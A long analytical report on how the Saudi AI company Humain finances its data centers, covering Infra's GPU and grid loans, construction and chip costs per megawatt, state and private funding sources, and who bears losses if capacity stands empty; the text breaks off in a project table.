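The other two technical criteria concern efficiency and reliability. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by what reaches the computers, so lower is better and 1.0 would be perfect. At 1.4, Humain's 25 MW of IT load would draw 35 MW from the grid, and 1 GW would draw 1.4 GW. Lenders elsewhere also check PUE. Hertel, a panelist in the discussion published as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data Center Financing Structures*, said his side looked at it for each deal and that most of the financings qualified as green loans. Infra's target applies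 only on a "best-effort basis", so a developer has to try to reach it but would not necessarily break the agreement by falling short.

Tier III is a level in a widely used classification of data centers. Operators of a Tier III site can shut down any part of the power or cooling system for maintenance without switching off the computers. Some unexpected faults can still interrupt service.

These rules fit a developer that borrows for one site with its own customers. Nexithon Technologies thinks that in Humain's case, Infra is relying more on the strength of the company's owners than on customer contracts. If so, Humain's loans will be a poor model for a private developer without a sovereign wealth fund and an oil company behind it. Infra has not explained how it applied the criteria to Humain, so Nexithon's view remains an inference.

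### What the parties have not disclosed

As of November 25, neither party had disclosed the price of the loans, their length or how much Humain had drawn, according to Nexithon Technologies. Infra also had not published what secured the loans.

The interest rate and any fees determine how large a subsidy, if any, the loans contain. If Humain drew the full SAR 2.5 billion, each percentage point below the market rate would save it SAR 25 million in the first year. Infra could defend a below-market loan as a way to start a new market, but it could not also say that the loan shows the project is commercially attractive.

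The repayment period probably differs between the two agreements. Substations and power lines last for decades, while GPUs can lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. If Humain repaid the full GPU loan in equal parts over five years, it would owe SAR 220 million a year before interest. Over ten years it would owe SAR 110 million a year, but in the later years Infra would still be owed money for chips that might be worth very little. Separate agreements let Infra set a shorter schedule for the chips than for the grid, which may be why there are two.

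Security is property or a guarantee that a lender can claim if the borrower does not pay. Infra could take a claim on the GPUs and try to resell them, subject to American export rules. A substation is harder to resell, and Infra might have no claim on it if the grid operator takes ownership once it is built. A guarantee from PIF or Aramco would be worth much more than either. Shareholders do not normally have to repay a company's debts unless they have agreed to, and neither PIF nor Aramco has announced such an agreement. Nexithon Technologies is therefore using the term loosely when it calls Aramco's balance sheet "the collateral", referring to the cash Aramco is putting into Humain.

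Drawdown would be the clearest sign of progress. Nexithon Technologies suggests that drawing the full SAR 1.4 billion for the grid would show that Humain believed the demand was real. It would certainly show that construction was going ahead, but Humain could build the connections because the state wants them ready. Drawdown of the GPU loan may be the better test of demand, because chips lose value while they sit unused and a careful company would not order them long before it could rent them out.

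Public lenders can be more open about their terms than this. The US Department of Energy's *Program Guidance for the Title 17 Energy Financing Program* (2026) sets out eligible projects, application requirements, loan terms and evaluation criteria in one public document. Such guidance gives a program's general terms, though the rate on a particular loan may still be confidential. Humain's own terms may become public if it sells shares as planned, because a company that does so normally has to describe its main loans in the prospectus, including interest, repayment dates and security.

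## What 250 megawatts cost and what $1.2 billion covers

The January framework would provide up to $4.8 million for each of its 250 MW. A data center's buildings, power equipment and cooling cost roughly $11 million to $14 million per MW, and chips and networking add about $26 million per MW. The full $1.2 billion would therefore cover about two-fifths of the cost without chips and networking, or about an eighth of the cost with them.

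### The parts of the bill

The construction consultancy Turner & Townsend puts the cost of building a data center in Saudi Arabia at $10.80 per watt, or $10.8 million per MW, in the 2026 edition of its annual global cost index (CairoScene, *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres*, 2026). The UAE is cheaper at $9.20 per watt, and North America averages $12.06. The index draws on more than 500 live or recent projects, which makes it more reliable than most of the figures in circulation.

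The index prices a standard 60 MW facility, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*. In the 2025 edition, that facility used air cooling, according to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*. Racks of current AI chips give off too much heat for air alone and need liquid cooling. Liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs in the United States, according to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*. With the same premium, an AI data center in Saudi Arabia would cost $11.6 million to $11.9 million per MW.

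The consultancy leaves out land, utility works and the computers. The best public estimate for the computers is in *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and building permits. *Methodology* estimates $26 million per MW of IT load for servers and networks and $12 million per MW for the facility, land and utility works, a total of $38 million per MW.

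Combining these sources with Turner & Townsend's breakdown of American liquid-cooled sites gives an approximate bill for one megawatt in Saudi Arabia:

- The building costs about $1 million, plus $1.2 million for the contractor's overheads and fees. The structure lasts for decades.
- Electrical and cooling plant costs about $9.5 million. Transformers, backup generators, chillers and pumps typically last 15 to 25 years.
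- Chips, their servers and the network between them cost about $26 million. Their owners usually write them off over four to six years.
- The grid connection costs about $0.4 million, judging by Infra's grid loan, and lasts for decades. The true cost is higher if the loan covers only part of the work, and it excludes power stations.

These add up to about $38 million, the same as Epoch AI's total. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's model of a typical American site uses facility costs from Turner & Townsend's index.

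The same Epoch AI model spreads each cost over the years the equipment lasts and adds a return on the money invested. A dollar spent on servers then costs about 24 cents a year, and a dollar spent on the facility about 13 cents. On the figures above, the chips make up two-thirds of the purchase price but four-fifths of the yearly capital cost, because they have a shorter life.

### The buildings alone

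Alvarez & Marsal's estimate for Saudi Arabia, $11 million to $14 million per MW of IT load, also excludes the computers. The firm took the range from published global benchmarks and said that Saudi labor and power costs might put the country near the bottom of it. Turner & Townsend's survey supports that.

At these prices, 250 MW would cost $2.75 billion to $3.5 billion, and the framework's $1.2 billion would cover 34% to 44% of that. At Turner & Townsend's Saudi price plus the liquid-cooling premium, the total would be about $2.9 billion, and the framework would cover about 41%.

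Developers normally borrow only part of the cost. Alvarez & Marsal assumes that debt covers 50% to 75% of it, so the debt could range from $1.4 billion (half of the lower cost) to $2.6 billion (three-quarters of the higher one). Infra's $1.2 billion would then supply 46% to 87% of the borrowing. Humain and its partners would still need $0.7 billion to $1.75 billion of equity.

This would make Infra the main lender in most cases, which does not fit well with Alsallom's description of it as a fund that lends early so that others can follow. At the low end of the range, other lenders would need to provide less than $200 million. Infra's share of the total cost would also be about twice the 19% it committed on average to earlier projects.

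If the 250 MW is the sites' total power, about 190 MW would be left for the computers. The buildings would then cost $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion, and the framework would cover 45% to 57% of that.

CairoScene reports, however, that 52% of the experts Turner & Townsend surveyed had seen construction costs rise by more than 6% in 2026. A 6% increase would add $165 million to $210 million to the cost of building 250 MW, while the framework's ceiling is fixed.

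### Adding the chips

The plan Infra and Humain described in January included GPUs, so a sum that covers only the buildings leaves out most of it. Nvidia sells its most powerful chips in racks, which are cabinets that combine GPUs, ordinary processors and network switches. The GB300 NVL72, one of its current models, holds 72 GPUs.

An Nvidia NVL72 rack costs just under $5 million in recent purchase orders reviewed by Data Gravity, a newsletter on a venture investor's website, for *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). These were small orders, and big customers pay less. Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest cloud companies pay about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

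The number of GPUs in a megawatt follows from the rack's power draw:

1. One rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts (kW).
2. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment that the servers need, which brings the IT load to between 150 and 160 kW per rack.
3. One megawatt therefore supports 6.3 to 6.6 racks, or about 450 to 480 GPUs.
4. At $4 million a rack, the chips for one megawatt cost $25 million to $27 million. At $5 million, they cost $31 million to $33 million.

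Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per MW falls within the range for large buyers. A smaller buyer could pay much more. Data Gravity puts the cost of a rack installed and connected in an existing data center at about $5.7 million, or $36 million to $38 million per MW. Humain has not disclosed what it pays.

Nvidia's next model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, would change the number of chips per megawatt more than the cost. The rack also holds 72 GPUs and is in full production, according to NVIDIA. Morgan Stanley expects large buyers to pay about $7.8 million for it, and Data Gravity expects racks of this class to draw about 250 kW. One megawatt would then support about 250 GPUs and cost $27 million. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives higher estimates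 of $9.1 million per rack and up to $47 million per MW in total.

On Epoch AI's current figures, 250 MW of working AI data centers would cost $9.5 billion, with $6.5 billion going to servers and networks and $3 billion to the rest. The framework would cover just under 13% of that. The estimate is rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used $44 million per MW, which would make the total $11 billion. If the 250 MW includes cooling and other overheads, the total falls to about $7.5 billion and the framework's share rises to 16%.

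Whether Infra would be a dominant or minor lender therefore depends largely on who buys the chips. If a cloud company rents finished halls and installs its own chips, Humain needs about $3 billion, and Infra could lend much of it. If Humain buys the chips and rents out computing, it needs more than three times as much, and most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Humain plans to rent out a lot of computing. If the 84 MW in the Nvidia plan that The National reported in October is IT load, the chips alone would cost about $2.2 billion at Epoch AI's price.

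Alvarez & Marsal estimated that the debt needed to expand data center capacity to 1 GW by 2030 would be less than 1% of Saudi banks' private-sector lending, but this estimate also left out the chips. The expansion would add about 620 MW, and the chips would cost about $16 billion if all of the new capacity served AI. If developers also borrowed 50% to 75% of that cost, the total debt would be between 1.3% and 2.1% of the banks' private-sector lending. The banks could probably still lend that much, though less easily.

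### What the two loans buy

The GPU loan of up to $293.3 million for 25 MW works out at $11.7 million per MW. The loan is for chips, which cost at least twice that much per MW. The figure is almost the same as the cost per MW of the building, but this is a coincidence.

About 157 to 166 GB300 racks, with 11,300 to 12,000 GPUs, would fill 25 MW. The racks would cost between $630 million and $830 million, so the loan would pay for 35% to 47% of them. Alone, the loan would buy about 73 racks at the price for large buyers, enough to fill 11 or 12 MW, or about 59 racks at the price in Data Gravity's purchase orders, enough to fill 9 MW.

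The most likely reason for the gap is that Infra is financing part of the purchase and expects Humain or another lender to pay the remaining $330 million to $540 million. Humain might also be buying cheaper chips, since it has partnerships with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Defining "GPUs" as only the modules, without the surrounding equipment, explains only some of the difference. Data Gravity estimates that the 72 GPU modules in a rack cost about $3.4 million, and the loan would cover only a little over half of that cost.

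If Infra is lending 35% to 47% of the price, it is being more cautious than lenders usually are with buildings. That would be sensible, but Infra's money alone could not bring the 25 MW into operation. At these prices, ten such loans would leave more than half the cost of the chips for 250 MW uncovered.

The grid loan is $0.37 million per MW, about 1% of the cost of a working AI data center. Nexithon Technologies sees the loan as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. The bet is cheap because a developer that secures a connection and then waits for chips has tied up less than $0.4 million per MW, plus whatever it has spent on the building, compared with $26 million per MW in idle chips if it buys those first and waits for a connection.

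### Checking against Saudi projects

Recent Saudi contracts provide a check on the international benchmarks. The business magazine MEED covered two in October 2026. *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reports that Humain and center3, a subsidiary of stc, hired contractors for the first 16.2 MW of a site in Riyadh. *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain invited bids for a larger site called Al-Saad. The table also includes DataVolt's Riyadh project and the communications ministry's ambition for 2030.

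| Figure | Amount and capacity | $ million per MW | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January framework | Up to $1.2 billion, up to 250 MW | 4.8 | Financing, not the full cost |
| Al-Saad tender (MEED) | About $1 billion, 100 MW | 10.0 | Engineering, equipment and construction |
| Humain and center3 contract (MEED) | About $200 million, 16.2 MW | 12.3 | Building, electrical, cooling and infrastructure works |
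| DataVolt in Riyadh (Alvarez & Marsal) | About $500 million, 44 MW | 11.4 (15.2 if the sum is only the debt) | The facility, probably without computers |
| GPU loan | Up to $293.3 million, about 25 MW | 11.7 | Part of the cost of chips and their installation |
| Grid loan | Up to $373.3 million, up to 1,000 MW | 0.37 | Substations, power lines and grid connections |
| Ministry's ambition for 2030 (MCIT) | $130 billion, 3,000 MW | 43.3 | Apparently all capital spending, including chips |

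Turner & Townsend's Saudi price falls between the two MEED figures. Al-Saad is cheaper per megawatt, perhaps because it is larger, but its $1 billion is an estimate made before any contractor has won the work. MEED does not specify whether Al-Saad's 100 MW is IT load. The smaller contract may look expensive because the cost of a site's first phase often includes roads, pipes and cables that later phases will share. Humain and center3 plan to expand the smaller contract's site to 50 MW.

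DataVolt's figure is harder to interpret because Alvarez & Marsal describes a facility of "approximately $500 million" but cites an article whose headline gives a similar sum for the financing. If $500 million is the debt and covers three-quarters of the cost, the project would cost about $667 million, or $15.2 million per MW, which is above the firm's own range.

The ministry's numbers are the only Saudi ones that seem to include computers. Its brochure lists $130 billion and 3 GW among the country's AI ambitions for 2030. The most natural reading is $130 billion of cumulative capital spending and 3 GW of available capacity, or $43 million per MW. This is somewhat above Epoch AI's $38 million and close to its earlier $44 million. However, the ministry does not explain how it reached either number, and the spending might include power supply or replacement chips. If the 3 GW includes the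 467 MW that Saudi Arabia already has, the new capacity would cost about $51 million per MW. At $43 million per MW, 250 MW would cost $10.8 billion, and the framework would cover 11% of that.

These figures also make it hard to see how Humain could be 30% cheaper than its rivals, as Amin has said. Building in Saudi Arabia costs about $1.3 million per MW less than the North American average, but chips make up most of the bill and have a world price. Data Gravity estimates that a rack uses about $1.1 million of electricity over five years at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate of use, halving the price from 10 cents to 5 would save about $2.4 million per MW over five years. Together, the two savings are less than a tenth of the cost of the site and its electricity over that period. Amin may have meant the price of space and power without chips, where the saving would be proportionally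 larger, or Humain may be accepting lower profits.

### Why lenders treat GPUs differently

A lender can expect a data center building to stay useful long after the loan ends. If the first tenant leaves, another can move in, though the cooling may need upgrading for denser racks. GPUs keep working too, but each new generation does more computing for the same electricity, so customers will pay less for the old ones. Mark Richards of the law firm BCLP says in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that lenders should ask whether a customer will still pay for the capacity when the first contract ends, which matters much more than whether the equipment still works.

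Accounting practice gives a rough idea of the timing. Microsoft, Google and Oracle write off their AI servers over four to six years, and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave uses six, according to the newsletter Data Gravity. Data Gravity also says that rents fall with each new generation of chips, so most of a chip's income arrives in its early years. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW site costs about $7 billion a year to own and run if the computing equipment lasts seven years, but $13 billion if it lasts three. At the same cost per megawatt, 250 MW would cost about $1.75 billion a year in the first case and $3.25 billion in the second.

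The length of a chip loan therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose Humain fills the 25 MW with $650 million of chips, borrows the full $293 million from Infra, and the chips lose value evenly over five years. After four years the chips would be worth $130 million. If Humain were repaying the loan in equal amounts over five years, it would owe $59 million by then, less than half the chips' value. If it were repaying over ten years, it would owe $176 million, more than the chips were worth.

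A long customer contract reduces the risk, but Richards warns that it cannot make up for weak termination rights or a failure to set aside money for new hardware. Alvarez & Marsal recommends customer contracts of at least seven years, which is longer than many companies expect their chips to last. If Humain promises a customer up-to-date computing for seven years, it may have to buy a second set of chips before it has repaid the loan for the first.

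The price needed to cover a chip's costs also depends on how much customers use it. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 rack must earn $2.56 per GPU-hour to break even if customers use it 90% of the time, and $3.84 at 60%. A tenant who pays a fixed rent for a hall takes on the risk of low usage, but a company that rents out its own GPUs by the hour shares that risk with its lenders.

Richards expects three kinds of finance to develop for computing equipment. Project finance relies on customers' fixed payments for one site. Structured finance pools many leases and relies partly on reselling or re-renting the chips. Corporate credit relies on a company's promise to pay regardless of what happens to the equipment. If Nexithon is right that Infra is depending on Humain's owners, the GPU loan would be closest to corporate credit.

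In his view, the asset worth financing is the whole system around the chips, including cooling, contracts, a competent operator and land with power. Scarce power can keep a site valuable even when its owner has to replace all the hardware. By that reasoning, the grid loan finances the more durable of the two assets, if data centers eventually use the connections.

Private investors may yet take on more of the chip risk. In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums with six large investment firms and banks for platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If those platforms begin lending in Saudi Arabia on reasonable terms, Infra will find it harder to argue that GPUs need state money. So far the platforms exist only as memorandums, and BCLP, which advises on such deals, cautions that the investors' presence "does not make every GPU bankable".

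## Where the rest of the money comes from and who bears the risk

Most of the money Humain has clearly lined up comes from the Saudi state or a company the state controls. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash, PIF has put in an undisclosed amount, and Infra has signed its two loans. Foreign and private Saudi investors appear mainly in plans and press reports. If the data centers stand empty, PIF and Aramco will lose money first, and Infra could lose money after them.

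At the prices in the previous section, Humain and its partners would need another $1.55 billion to $2.3 billion beyond the January framework's $1.2 billion for the buildings alone, or about $8.3 billion if they also bought the chips. Some coverage of the framework implied that Humain would not need to raise more money. *Humain and Infra Set up $1.2bn Financing Package* (Oladimeji, 2026), for example, described the $1.2 billion as the sum Humain "needs" to build 250 MW.

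The table sorts Humain's known sources of money by how firm they are. "Signed" means there is a binding contract, "planned" means Humain or a partner has announced the idea, and "reported" means unnamed people gave the details to news agencies.

| Source | Amount | Status | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | Undisclosed | Paid, at least in part | Saudi state |
| Aramco's cash | About $2.6 billion during 2026 | Signed; amount paid so far undisclosed | Majority state-owned company |
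| Infra's November loans | Up to $667 million | Signed; drawdown undisclosed | Saudi state |
| AirTrunk partnership | About $3 billion at first | Planned | Blackstone, a Canadian pension investor and possibly Humain |
| Stock market listing | No figure | Planned, by 2029 | Public shareholders |
| Data center fund | $2.5 billion at first | Reported | Saudi and foreign investors |
| Goldman Sachs package | At least $5.3 billion | Reported | Lenders not named |

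Adding these amounts could count some money twice, since the fund might use loans that Goldman Sachs arranges. The list is also incomplete. Semafor reports that Humain has borrowed against contracts with large technology companies, but the lenders and amounts are not public.

### Aramco and PIF

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on November 1, 2026, about a year after announcing it, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Like the January framework, the deal began as a preliminary agreement. The October 2025 term sheet depended on final contracts and regulatory approvals. Preliminary agreements between Saudi state bodies can therefore become binding.

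Aramco is contributing about SAR 9.9 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the joint press release, which describes the cash as going "from Aramco to HUMAIN". If PIF had instead sold some of its own shares and kept the proceeds, the sale would have given Humain no money to build with. PIF and Aramco did not disclose how much of the cash Humain had received by the closing.

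Aramco can easily afford its contribution to Humain. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). The contribution equals less than nine days of that cash flow.

The other assets are harder to value. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed two that Aramco owned in 2025: its subsidiary Aramco Digital, and a data center with 19,000 inference chips from the American company Groq. Aramco had announced a further $1.5 billion to expand that data center. If $2.6 billion of cash alone were a fair price for 49%, Humain would be worth about $5.4 billion, and counting the other assets would raise that figure. But two state-controlled owners negotiated the price, so it is weak evidence of what an outside investor would pay.

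PIF's contribution is the largest unknown. Hancock reported in Fortune that state capital has funded most of Humain's growth so far, but gave no total. Some of that capital came as assets when PIF transferred the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, another AI company it wholly owned, to Humain in 2025.

Aramco's cash would more than cover the $0.7 billion to $1.75 billion of equity needed for the buildings for 250 MW. But Humain's target, according to the November press release, is 3 GW of data center capacity by 2030. That would cost about $114 billion at Epoch AI's price, or $36 billion if tenants brought all the chips. Aramco's cash is about 2% of the first figure and 7% of the second.

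### Why PIF wants its companies to draw less on it

Those costs help explain PIF's caution. Paying the full $114 billion would mean spending the equivalent of about 12% of the $933 billion PIF managed in July 2025 on a single company. Hancock gives a lower Humain target of 1.9 GW by 2030, which would cost about $72 billion, but also one of more than 6 GW by 2034. Reaching 6 GW would cost about $228 billion, or about a quarter of PIF's assets.

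PIF has many other companies to support, and the government is restraining its own spending. Davis, the Alvarez & Marsal adviser, told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain also competes for bank loans with other projects in the government's Vision 2030 economic program, which Alvarez & Marsal estimates are seeking $100 billion to $150 billion of project finance from the same lenders.

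The Aramco deal shows how PIF can meet this goal without the state as a whole taking less risk. Every dollar Aramco puts into Humain is one PIF does not have to provide. But the state owns most of Aramco, as Business Standard's *Saudi Aramco Q3 net profit rises 35% on higher oil prices* (2026) notes, and Aramco cannot pay the government dividends with cash it spends on data centers. The deal makes sense for PIF's own finances, especially while high oil prices are lifting Aramco's profits, but it does much less to bring in private money.

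### Plans for outside money

The largest named foreign partner is AirTrunk, a data center company owned by Blackstone and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board. In October 2025, AirTrunk and Humain announced a partnership to finance, build and run data centers in Saudi Arabia, with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). Amin said the effort would probably grow and might eventually include other firms, such as BlackRock.

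Amin has since called this a $3 billion commitment from Blackstone, which is a stronger claim than Bloomberg's description. The $3 billion is the size of the joint investment, and Humain may be paying part of it and lenders a larger part. If debt covers 50% to 75% of the cost, the partners would together put in only $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion of equity. In September 2026, Middle East AI News still described Blackstone's role as "investment interest".

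Humain has also sought a much larger loan. In May 2026 it appointed Goldman Sachs to arrange at least SAR 20 billion ($5.3 billion), according to Reuters' sources cited in *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain's data centers* (Ismail, 2026). The money would help pay for data centers and GPUs with a combined capacity of 2 GW. That is about $2.7 million per MW, or 7% of the cost of a complete site implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The package therefore looks like a first installment, unless customers will supply most of the rest. This money was also less certain in May than Infra's had been in January, because Humain had only appointed a bank to look for lenders, whereas it had already agreed on terms with Infra.

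Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list Humain on stock markets in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis sees several advantages: Humain would never have to repay shareholders' money, lenders would learn more from audited accounts, and a public record could lower the interest rate on Humain's debt. He also sees a problem with the timing, because new shareholders in 2029 would be buying into a company in the middle of construction, with most of its capital spending still to come.

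Money from a listing in 2029 would come too late to pay contractors in 2027, but it could help repay the loans used to pay them. Alsallom's argument for lending early depends on private money arriving eventually.

Humain also plans to use investors' money for a global venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin said could launch by the end of 2026. Startups that want money from the fund must agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ people in the country. This might bring Humain customers, but if Humain supplies much of the fund's money, it will partly be paying for its own sales.

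### The $2.5 billion fund

A September 2026 Bloomberg report, published in Arabic by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, described a separate fund for data centers. Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion in debt and equity from Saudi and foreign investors. The fund would help finance 250 MW of data center capacity that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, which could eventually grow to 1 GW.

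These details came from unnamed people. Amin had announced a fund earlier that week without giving its size. Humain, Al Moammar and BSF Capital, the Saudi investment bank that was planned to manage the fund, declined to comment. BSF Capital would need approval from Saudi Arabia's Capital Market Authority before approaching investors, which could take two to three months. Even if it had applied on the day of the report, it probably could not have started approaching them until November or December.

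The initial target equals $10 million per MW, the same as MEED's estimate for the Al-Saad site. At Alvarez & Marsal's prices, it would cover 71% to 91% of the cost of the buildings, but only about a quarter of the cost once chips are included. The fund's investors would therefore probably finance buildings, power equipment and cooling, and Humain or its customers would buy the chips. The $501 million contract that Middle East AI News attributes to Al Moammar would pay for only about 36 to 46 MW at Alvarez & Marsal's prices, so it probably covers a first phase.

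The fund resembles the investment platform that Infra and Humain agreed to explore in January. Both would invest in Saudi data centers with money from Saudi and foreign investors, and both plans included a figure of 250 MW. But Infra was to anchor the platform with Humain, and Bloomberg's report mentions neither Infra nor the platform. Middle East AI News described Infra's $1.2 billion as already "secured" by Humain before the fund, which repeats the error of January's headlines but also suggests that the two are separate. There is too little evidence to conclude that the fund and the platform are the same.

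If the fund is the platform, Infra can claim some credit for the private money the fund raises. Otherwise, Humain is trying to raise twice the January ceiling from investors without Infra's help, and it seems to need a state lender less. The fund and the framework might also be financing the same 250 MW. In that case, the fund and the full framework would total $3.7 billion, more than the buildings would cost, unless Infra's loans supplied part of the fund's debt.

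### Does Infra draw in private lenders?

Infra's clearest case of lending to data centers alongside a bank predates the Humain framework. In February 2025, it signed a cooperation agreement with Arab National Bank to finance four data centers in Riyadh and Dammam for their owner, Alfanar Projects. *Saudi Infrastructure Fund, anb finance SAR 1.32 bn 4 data centers* (Ismail, 2025) gives their combined capacity as 19.2 MW. It describes the SAR 1.32 billion ($352 million) as the total investment value, which would normally include the owner's equity, though the headline makes it look like the loan amount.

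The agreement shows that a commercial bank was willing to lend alongside Infra, but not whether it would have lent without Infra, because the two did not publish their shares or terms. If Infra provided 19% of the investment, its average for earlier projects, it would have lent about SAR 250 million, and the bank might have supplied most of the debt. Infra's loan would have mattered most if it was subordinated or ran for longer than the bank would accept. If both lent on the same terms, the bank might well have been able to provide all the debt itself.

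The Alfanar sites are also a poor guide to Humain's. They average 4.8 MW, less than half the 10 MW minimum that Nexithon Technologies gives for Infra's current program. They cost about $18 million per MW, well above Alvarez & Marsal's range, perhaps because small sites spread shared costs over fewer megawatts.

DataVolt's project in Riyadh is a better test of whether banks will finance a large data center without Infra, which does not appear in Alvarez & Marsal's account of the project. DataVolt is private. According to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026), a firm set up by two wealthy Saudi families founded it in 2023. Humain's agreement to take 36 of the project's 44 MW, or 82%, made it attractive to banks. Greenberg Traurig likewise finds that the identity of the main customer often affects how a Saudi data center raises money.

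But the banks had still not completed the deal in August 2026, two months after EnterpriseAM described it as close. DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, expected to secure financing within six months for all of the company's Saudi sites under construction, according to MENA Startup Digest's *DataVolt Expects Financing for Saudi AI Data Centres Within Six Months*. The case therefore shows that banks were interested in lending against a contract with Humain, but does not yet show that they did.

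Alvarez & Marsal gives a figure of $500 million for the project, which could be the loan or the whole cost. The price per megawatt suggests the whole cost, since $11.4 million per MW is close to the $10 million per MW that Martin's figures imply for DataVolt's separate 100 MW site at NEOM.

The $500 million is probably the project's whole cost, in which case banks would lend about $375 million and DataVolt's owners would provide $125 million. But it could be the bank loan alone. MEED's *DataVolt seeks firms for Riyadh 72MW data centre* (2025) put the investment in a DataVolt project in the Al-Janadariyah area at about SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). Three-quarters of that, the banks' share, is $500 million, which would leave the owners to provide $167 million. However, that project may be at another site, and its 72 MW does not match the 44 MW in the later account.

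A DataVolt project in Uzbekistan further supports Alsallom's point. DataVolt wants non-recourse loans, in which lenders expect repayment from a single site's income and have little or no claim on the developer's other assets. Such loans are common for power and water plants but harder to arrange for data centers with several customers. In June DataVolt completed one of up to $150 million over 12 years for a 12 MW site in Tashkent. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a lender owned by governments, is providing $78 million, and other development lenders are joining it. DataVolt needed these lenders even though it had leased nearly all of the first 6 MW. Such a loan may be easier to raise in Saudi Arabia, but in this case, at least, development lenders went first.

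Private lenders might also be able to do some of what Infra does. Alvarez & Marsal argues that private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, will accept construction and early leasing risks that banks refuse. Competition between these funds and banks can lower the interest rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Once a site is finished and has tenants, its owner can replace the first loan with a longer one from institutional investors, or issue sukuk, Islamic bonds that insurers and pension funds buy.

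That refinancing would be a good time to judge Infra. If private lenders repaid its loans and took its place, Alsallom could say that early state lending had worked as he intended. Infra is still the only lender in TradeArabia's account of the November loans.

### Who loses if the capacity stands empty

The terms of the loans determine how much of the loss from an empty data center falls on parties other than its owners. Suppose, for example, that the chips for 25 MW cost $650 million, and Humain borrows $293 million of this from Infra through the GPU loan and pays the other $357 million itself. If no customers come and Humain resells the chips for 30% of their cost, or $195 million, the total loss is $455 million before interest and running costs.

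If the chips are Infra's only security, Infra recovers the $195 million and loses the rest of its loan. If Infra can also claim Humain's other assets, and they are worth enough, it gets all its money back and the owners bear the entire loss.

| Who loses | Infra can claim only the chips | Infra can claim all of Humain's assets |
|---|---|---|
| PIF, through its 51% | $182 million | $232 million |
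| Aramco, through its 49% | $175 million | $223 million |
| Infra | $98 million | Nothing |
| Total | $455 million | $455 million |

The state bears most of the loss either way. PIF and Infra are state bodies, and the government, as Aramco's majority owner, bears more than half of Aramco's share. Aramco's other shareholders would lose less than $112 million even in the second case, which is little for a company that earned $31.2 billion in a quarter. They have more reason to worry that the government will want Aramco to put in more cash after 2026 if Humain runs short.

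PIF and Aramco would not have to repay Humain's debts unless they have guaranteed them. They might still rescue the company, because a default by the national AI company would embarrass the government and could make it harder for other state companies to borrow. A lender that expects a rescue may worry less about whether Humain has customers.

Infra could face a larger loss on the grid loan. Humain would be paying for substations to serve future data centers, and if those never opened, the repayments would have to come from its other business or its owners. If Humain drew both loans in full and repaid nothing, and Infra recovered nothing from its security, Infra would lose SAR 2.5 billion, or 29% of everything it had committed to projects by mid-2025. The government would then have to give Infra more capital or accept that Infra could lend less.

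Banks are better protected at DataVolt's Riyadh site. If Humain's contract has the take-or-pay terms that Alvarez & Marsal recommends, Humain must pay for its 36 MW even if it finds no users. PIF and Aramco would bear the cost of the unused capacity, while DataVolt collected its rent and repaid the banks. The banks would supply private money, but the state would carry much of the risk through Humain. That risk resembles the contingent liabilities that the IMF asked the government to monitor, although it would not appear among Infra's loans.

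The banks would be at risk only if Humain stopped paying. DataVolt would then have to find new tenants for most of the site. If the site's value fell more than 25% below its cost, the banks would begin to lose money too.

Whether investors in the $2.5 billion fund bear the risk of empty halls depends on how the fund earns its income. If Humain pays the fund a fixed rent for the buildings, PIF and Aramco will again bear most of that risk, but if the fund's income depends on how much space customers take, its investors will bear it. Cautious pension funds would probably prefer fixed rent, but the state would then have attracted their money without passing on much of the risk.

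Buyers of Humain's shares in a listing would have no such protection, since they would be owners alongside PIF and Aramco. By 2029, though, the first 250 MW may already have succeeded or failed. They would then see the results before investing, and most of their risk would lie in capacity Humain had not yet built.

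## What Humain is building and who will use it

Humain has at least two clusters of AI chips running in Saudi Arabia, and it has hired contractors for several hundred megawatts of data centers. Neither Humain nor Infra has said which project the January framework would finance, and four of Humain's projects match the framework's 250 MW. Outside companies have discussed taking about 900 MW of capacity, but no binding contract for any of it is public. Two companies that have received money from Humain or Aramco account for five-sixths of that capacity.

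### From running clusters to plans

The table sorts the main projects by how far they have progressed. Some rows may overlap, because one can describe a cluster of chips and another the building that houses it.

| Project | Capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud cluster | Undisclosed; about 35 MW planned by mid-2027 | Running |
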